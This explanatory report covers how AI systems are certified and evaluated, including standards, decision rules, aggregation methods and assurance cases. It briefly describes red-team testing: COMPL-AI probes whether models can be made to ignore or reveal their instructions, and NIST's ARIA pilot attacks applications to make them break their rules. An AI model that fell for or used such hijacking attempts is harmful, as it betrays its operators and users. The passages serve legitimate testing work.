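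ISO/IEC 42001 is broader still, covering how an organisation manages its use or development of AI, including responsibilities, risk management and continual improvement. Even a company that only buys AI can obtain the certificate. LNE recommends the standard as preparation for the AI Act, but the Commission found it unsuitable for meeting Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. Wrongly holding back 80 day students may hardly affect the supplier's objectives, but it is the kind of harm the Act addresses.

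iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from JTC 21, identifies the international standard for certifying products, processes and services as the preferred basis for outside assessment of high-risk systems, rather than the standard for certifying management systems. This fits the Act because most of its technical requirements concern the AI system itself.

### COMPL-AI

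While the official standards were delayed, researchers tried to derive tests directly from the law. The best-known attempt is COMPL-AI, published in 2024 by Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They grouped the Act's requirements under six principles, turned these into 18 technical requirements for language models, and looked for benchmarks to measure each one.

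The mapping links Article 15 to a requirement called "robustness and predictability". The tests for this requirement include rewording questions and checking whether a model contradicts itself. For security, testers try to make the model ignore or reveal its instructions. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested 12 models. Reuters reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came first with 0.89. Some scores on individual requirements were much lower. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.38 for resisting attempts to hijack its instructions. These models are now far out of date, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

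COMPL-AI's steps from legal text to score are public, so lawyers and engineers can dispute its interpretation of the law and its choice of benchmarks. The Commission welcomed it as a first step but did not adopt it as an official test, and its scores have no legal effect.

The Act also sets no threshold for these scores, so nobody can tell from it whether 0.75 for robustness is a pass. A high average does not make up for failing one requirement, because a provider must meet each of them. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for some requirements, such as explainability. Existing benchmarks may not measure what the law addresses. For example, COMPL-AI's bias tests include the question set BBQ, which may partly measure reasoning rather than bias.

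Another gap is that COMPL-AI tests a language model without a particular use, whereas Article 15 applies to high-risk systems with a stated purpose, such as predicting which students will fail. The supplier must therefore still test its finished product, even if the underlying model scores well.

### Other ways to get from requirements to tests

Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, propose assessing AI systems without waiting for standards. At METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, they are developing a scheme in which the client supplies its own list of requirements. An assessor would examine the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases, from design to disposal, for a total of 15 steps.

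This would let testing start at once and fit each use. However, manufacturers would be free to interpret properties such as fairness themselves, so two certificates could cover very different requirements. If the college's supplier defined fairness as equal error rates, its system could pass even though its flags are correct much less often for day students. A buyer would need the list of requirements as well as the certificate.

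Singapore has taken a voluntary approach. Its media and technology regulator launched the AI Verify framework in 2022 and released the software to the public a year later. Companies use the framework to check themselves against 11 principles. The software runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. For principles such as accountability and human oversight, a company answers questions about its processes and supplies documents as evidence. The company can show the resulting report to customers.

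| | EU AI Act | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Tests | Mostly left to standards that are still drafts | Included in the software |
| Pass mark | "Appropriate" level | None |
| Usual assessor | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | The company itself |
| Consequence of a bad result | The provider may not sell the system | None in law |

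AI Verify had working tests years before the EU had a harmonised standard, partly because nobody had to agree on what counts as a failure. The original software tests systems that classify or predict, such as the college's, and Singapore added a separate tool for language models in 2024. A company can withhold a poor report, so the reports buyers see may be better than average.

Neither approach provides the missing threshold. A government could set one by law for a narrow use, as it does for shop scales, but it would first have to decide how many errors people should have to accept.

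### Who may evaluate

A credible outside evaluation needs independence, competence and access, and an evaluator that is strong in one may be weak in another. A university group may have no ties to a developer but see only the public version of its model. A former employee may know where to look for problems but still own shares in the company.

The EU's AI Office is trying to turn these conditions into scores for outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should understand the risk in question, know how to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts asked for clarifications, including on how to score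 financial independence, which is difficult because developers usually pay for the work. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer has much more to lose from an unfavourable report than one that earns 5%.

The Omnibus introduces codes that show which products and which types of AI each notified body is competent to assess. A body with long experience of infusion pumps does not necessarily know how to test a neural network. Notified bodies have a legal right to the evidence they need, including training and test data, whereas an evaluator under a private contract sees only what the developer agrees to show.

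The conflict of interest is clearest when one organisation gives advice and then certifies the result. The AI Act forbids notified bodies to do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. For ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, LNE offers both certification and help in preparing for it, including an explanation of the standard and a practice audit, "to optimise your chances of success". Explaining a standard in general terms does little harm. The practice audit is a greater concern, because LNE would cast doubt on its own advice if it told a client which faults to correct and then refused the certificate.

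Using separate staff for the two services would reduce the problem, but both teams would still work for an organisation that earns money from satisfied clients. Getting advice from one organisation and the certificate from another would be a stronger safeguard. In small countries, or for rare kinds of AI, there may not be two competent organisations.

### The case for outside certification

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers need certificates because they cannot see quality themselves. Drawing on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", they reason that if a careful supplier and a careless one make the same promises, buyers discount both, and the careful supplier cannot recover the cost of its testing. Publishing more information does not solve this, because a company that describes its product's weaknesses helps competitors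 and people who might sue it, while a company that stays silent avoids that risk.

They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, but the results fit the argument that investors would reward careful companies if they could identify them.

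One obvious objection to verification is its cost. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, before anyone had written the standards, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000–7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2–4% of its value. Much of the cost is the same whether a supplier has five customers or 5,000, so certification can favour large companies. To address this, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. This lowers their costs, but a student wrongly held back by a small supplier's software is harmed as much as one held back by a large supplier's.

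Critics also expect certification to become box-ticking, with companies producing the documents an auditor wants and learning nothing from them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues partly share this concern because they think companies may attempt no more than the legal minimum. They want certificates to be based on independently verified results from real use, including evidence that a system does some good.

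Such a certificate would be more useful to the college than one covering the supplier's procedures, but it would be hard to award. Whether the software helps students depends on the introductory class and on how tutors treat the flags, so good results at one college would not show that it works at another. Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their argument on certification in healthcare, sustainability and security, not on a trial of certified AI systems.

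The case for certification is strongest where mistakes are serious and the buyer cannot test the product, as when a small hospital buys a sepsis alarm. The certificate should then specify the version, the type of patients in the test, the thresholds and who chose them. The case is weaker for software that drafts routine letters, because a buyer can easily try it first.

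## Reaching one decision from different kinds of result

Even when a certificate states its thresholds, someone must still decide what to do with a result close to one of them, such as the college software's result for day students. Suppose a contract allows a system at most 10% errors, and a test on about 620 cases finds 8.5%, with a margin of 2.2 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.3% to 10.7%.

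### Decision rules for one requirement

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with seven other international bodies, sets out metrologists' standard rules for such cases. Under simple acceptance, the system passes because 8.5% is below the 10% limit. Under guarded acceptance, the result must be below the limit by a safety margin called a guard band. The guard band is often as wide as the margin of error, which here lowers the acceptance limit to 7.8%, so the same system fails.

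The guide also gives a formula for the probability that the system really meets the limit:

probability = Φ((limit − result) / u)

Here u is the standard uncertainty, about half the 95% margin, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With u = 1.1, the system has a 91% probability of meeting the limit, so a buyer who accepts it takes a 9% risk that it doesn't.

Accepting a bad system mainly harms the buyer, so metrologists call the probability of this mistake the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good system. The table shows both risks under three rules for a test of 620 cases. The third rule, guarded rejection, fails a system only if its result is clearly above the limit.

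| Rule | Highest result that passes | Chance of rejecting a system with a true rate of 8.5% | Chance of accepting a system with a true rate of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 10% | 8% | 23% |
| Guarded acceptance | 7.8% | 72% | under 1% |
| Guarded rejection | 12.2% | under 1% | 83% |

Guarded rejection suits cases where a false accusation is serious. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar is accurate to about 2%. The police issue a ticket only for readings of 107 km/h or more, to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. An authority that wants to ban an AI system might need similar proof. A result between 7.8% and 12.2% might then be too uncertain to justify either certifying the system or banning it.

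For a test of a given size, reducing one risk increases the other, but a larger test can reduce both. With four times as many cases, the margin would halve to 1.1 points and the guarded limit would rise to 8.9%, so a result of 8.5% would pass.

The 91% also depends on the assumption that little was known about the system beforehand. If comparable products had error rates averaging 12%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, using Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with the test result would lower the probability to 62%.

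*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, offers a compromise with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The result of 8.5% would be a conditional pass, meaning it is inside the limit but not by a safe margin. ILAC expects the customer and the laboratory to agree on the rule before measurement begins, so that neither can pick the rule that gives the verdict it wants.

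UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, states in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance criteria alone do not make a valid decision rule. One of ILAC's examples also requires the margin to be less than a third of the limit. For a limit of 10%, a margin of 2.2 points meets this condition, but a margin of 4 points, from a test of about 190 cases, would not.

### Averages, minimums and profiles

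A buyer usually has several requirements. Suppose system A scores 98 out of 100 for performance and 50 for explainability, while system B scores 72 for both.

| Method | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 74 | 72 | A |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 70 | 72 | B |
| Minimum of 60 for each property | Fails | Passes | B |
| Profile with no total | 98 and 50 | 72 and 72 | Left to the buyer |

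An average lets a surplus in one property make up for any shortfall in another. With equal weights, A would still beat B even if A's explainability score fell to 47. The result also depends on the weights, because A wins only if performance counts for more than about 46% of the total.

Even with equal weights, the choice of scale can decide which system has the higher average. If the evaluator stretches the explainability scale so that 40 becomes 0 and 80 becomes 100, A's explainability score falls from 50 to 25 and B's rises from 72 to 80. The averages are then 61.5 for A and 76 for B.

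Averaging is especially hard to defend when the requirement protects someone who does not benefit from higher scores elsewhere. If the college owes Ana an explanation for her flag, it cannot meet that obligation by making better predictions about other students. A minimum prevents this trade-off. The geometric mean only makes it harder, since A would win again if its explainability rose to 53.

Minimums have drawbacks too. If A and B were sepsis alarms that detected 98% and 72% of cases, rejecting A for its poor explanations would mean missing 26 more of every 100 sepsis cases. A minimum therefore makes sense for requirements that a high score elsewhere can't make up for, and an average makes sense for preferences. Whoever sets the minimum at 60 also has to justify that number. Adel and colleagues treat the necessary accuracy as a user requirement, which a clinician might set higher than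 someone in a less sensitive field.

Requiring a system to meet many minimums at once can be very strict. If a system truly meets ten requirements and has a 95% chance of passing each test, it has a 60% chance of passing all ten, assuming the tests are independent. Adding a guard band to every test would lower that chance further.

A profile avoids these calculations by reporting each result separately. If one system is at least as good as the other on every property, the buyer can choose it without any weights. Neither A nor B meets that condition, so the buyer has to decide whether 26 points of performance are worth 22 points of explainability, but can at least see the trade-off. A sensible procedure is to apply the minimums first and then compare the profiles of the systems that remain.

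### Measurement trees

A profile with dozens of results is hard to read. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurement tree, which gives one overall value but keeps the calculation visible. The individual data are at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it with a stated function, such as the mean or the maximum. If one property has the values 1 and 3 and another has 2 and 2, using the mean throughout gives 2 for both properties and 2 overall. Using the maximum gives 3 for the first property, 2 for the second and 3 overall.

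NIST tried the method in a pilot evaluation called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: planning trips, planning meals, and discussing television series without giving away the plot. Each application faced a fixed set of prompts, attacks by people trying to make it break its rules, and ordinary use by testers. Experts annotated the conversations, and the attackers and testers filled in questionnaires.

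To combine these data, the researchers converted every result to a risk score from 0 to 10. A yes-or-no check can be scored by counting each "yes" as 10 and each "no" as 0, then averaging, so two violations in ten conversations would give 2. The published scores for users' ratings are consistent with converting the best rating, 7, to 0 and the worst, 1, to 10, so a typical rating of 6 becomes 1.67.

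Greenberg and colleagues publish trees for three applications. The last row shows what an average would have given, and is not part of their method.

| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attacks | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk (maximum of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

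The tree lets readers trace the meal planner's score of 6.30, which is the mean of annotators' scores on five checks in the test with fixed prompts: 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for failing to address the request, 5.33 for breaking its rules, 4.24 for outdated information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. NIST's appendices (2025) list only eight prompts for this test, so a few bad answers determined the score. Ordinary users rated the same application much better, at 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed faults, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may have been unrealistic.

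The nodes have no explicit weights, but every summary function weights the results implicitly. The maximum gives all the weight to the worst test, so the meal planner's developer could fix every problem found in ordinary use without improving the overall score. The mean can hide a serious fault among good results. The trip planner scored 3.00 for breaking its rules when given fixed prompts, but averaging this with three zeros and a 0.62 gives 0.72.

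The median can hide even more. The meal planner's user score is the median of five questionnaire items, including one on whether the application gave information that conflicted with the user's dietary restrictions or preferences. That item scored 3.33. If all the testers had strongly agreed that it did, the item's score would have risen to 10, but the median would have stayed at 2.03. A dangerous answer to someone with a nut allergy can therefore leave the tree's overall score unchanged, although anyone who opens that branch can see it.

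Evaluators also make choices before applying any summary function, such as how to count undecided cases. In one set of judgements about whether applications had broken their rules, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The share of violations is 25% if the undecided cases count as "no" and 40% if they count as "yes".

The pilot showed that researchers can combine such different evidence and trace a total back to its causes. It also found weaknesses that all three applications shared, including unnatural dialogue and superfluous information. But scores on some checks may reflect the annotators more than the applications. On the check for low-value information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in ordinary use, and all three scored 4.69 under attack. The whole pilot had only 65 annotations in the category that includes this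 check.

The scores have no margins of error, so nobody can apply a guard band to them, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. Their mathematics also limits ranking, because one tree counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every node, and A and B would fail that condition just as they do in a profile. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty and explore weights. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, describes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. In September, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations like the pilot.

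### The ISO/IEC quality model

Whoever builds a tree or a profile first has to decide which properties belong in it. The international quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, offers a ready-made list in two parts:

- product quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability
- quality in use: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk, and context coverage

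The model divides each property into narrower items. It adapts an older model for ordinary software and adds items such as robustness, people's ability to intervene, and the reduction of societal and ethical risks. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024) explains how to evaluate each item. For functional correctness, for instance, it suggests expert panels, simulations, field trials and comparison with the system the AI will replace.

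The ISO guidance deliberately gives no thresholds, because these vary with the system, and it does not combine the results into a total. Its quality model is therefore a good checklist but a poor basis for a simple average. Transparency appears under both usability and satisfaction, so averaging all the subdivisions would count it twice. Explainability has no heading of its own. ISO has marked the guidance for revision.

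### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines results by argument instead of arithmetic. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular use, divides it into supporting claims, and links each of these to evidence. The safety cases in the UN rules for driverless vehicles are one kind. The college might claim that it can responsibly use its software this year to choose students for the introductory class:

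| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds most students who would fail | It found 80% in each group last year | The exam has moved, so this year's students may differ |
| Few students repeat the class needlessly | It flagged 10% of the students who passed | One in three flags is wrong for day students |
| Tutors correct its mistakes | Records of flags they overruled | They may approve most flags without reading the file |
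| The college can explain a flag | Staff reran the software to check its explanations | Nobody has asked students whether they understand them |

This format can include error rates, staff records and legal opinions without converting them to a common scale. People using it must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, which a score leaves out. If the main claim needs all four supporting claims, an unanswered objection to one of them undermines the whole case, so high accuracy cannot make up for tutors who never read the files.

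The method's weakness is that people who already believe a system is safe may collect only evidence that agrees with them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The college should therefore ask someone who did not write its safety case to look for objections.

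### Accuracy and explainability

A buyer has to choose between accuracy and explainability only if no available system offers both. Some requirements do conflict unavoidably, such as certain definitions of fairness when groups have different base rates. Many engineers have assumed that accuracy and explainability conflict too, because complex models can fit patterns that simple ones can't. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this idea with a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the least explainable.

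In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replied that the chart was not based on data. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions, simple and complex models often do about equally well. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. People can also find errors more easily in a model they understand, which may make the final system more accurate.

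COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, is one of her main examples. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that it was right for 65.4% of defendants, while a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because reoffending may be so hard to predict from the available data that no model can do much better.

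*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compares seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs. The interpretable models add up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can see how a feature such as age affects the prediction. The researchers found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

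The results for images are more mixed. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues made networks identify concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use these to name the species. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% when the researchers trained the two stages together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, however, the networks that used concepts did slightly better than the ordinary one. They also need training images labelled with the concepts, and this labelling costs money.

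An interpretable model may still be hard for its users to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) tested this with people, using models for education and housing. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but people did not understand the interpretable models better than the black boxes. One likely reason was that extra information confused them.

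These experiments did not test large language models, which a short formula cannot replace. For software like the college's, which works with a table of grades and absences, a supplier that blames poor explainability on the need for accuracy should have to prove it. The supplier can train a good interpretable model on the same data, test both models on the same students, and report the difference with its margin of error. The scores of A and B cannot prove this, because the two products may differ in their data and their developers' skill. A third system might score 96 for performance and 72 for explainability.
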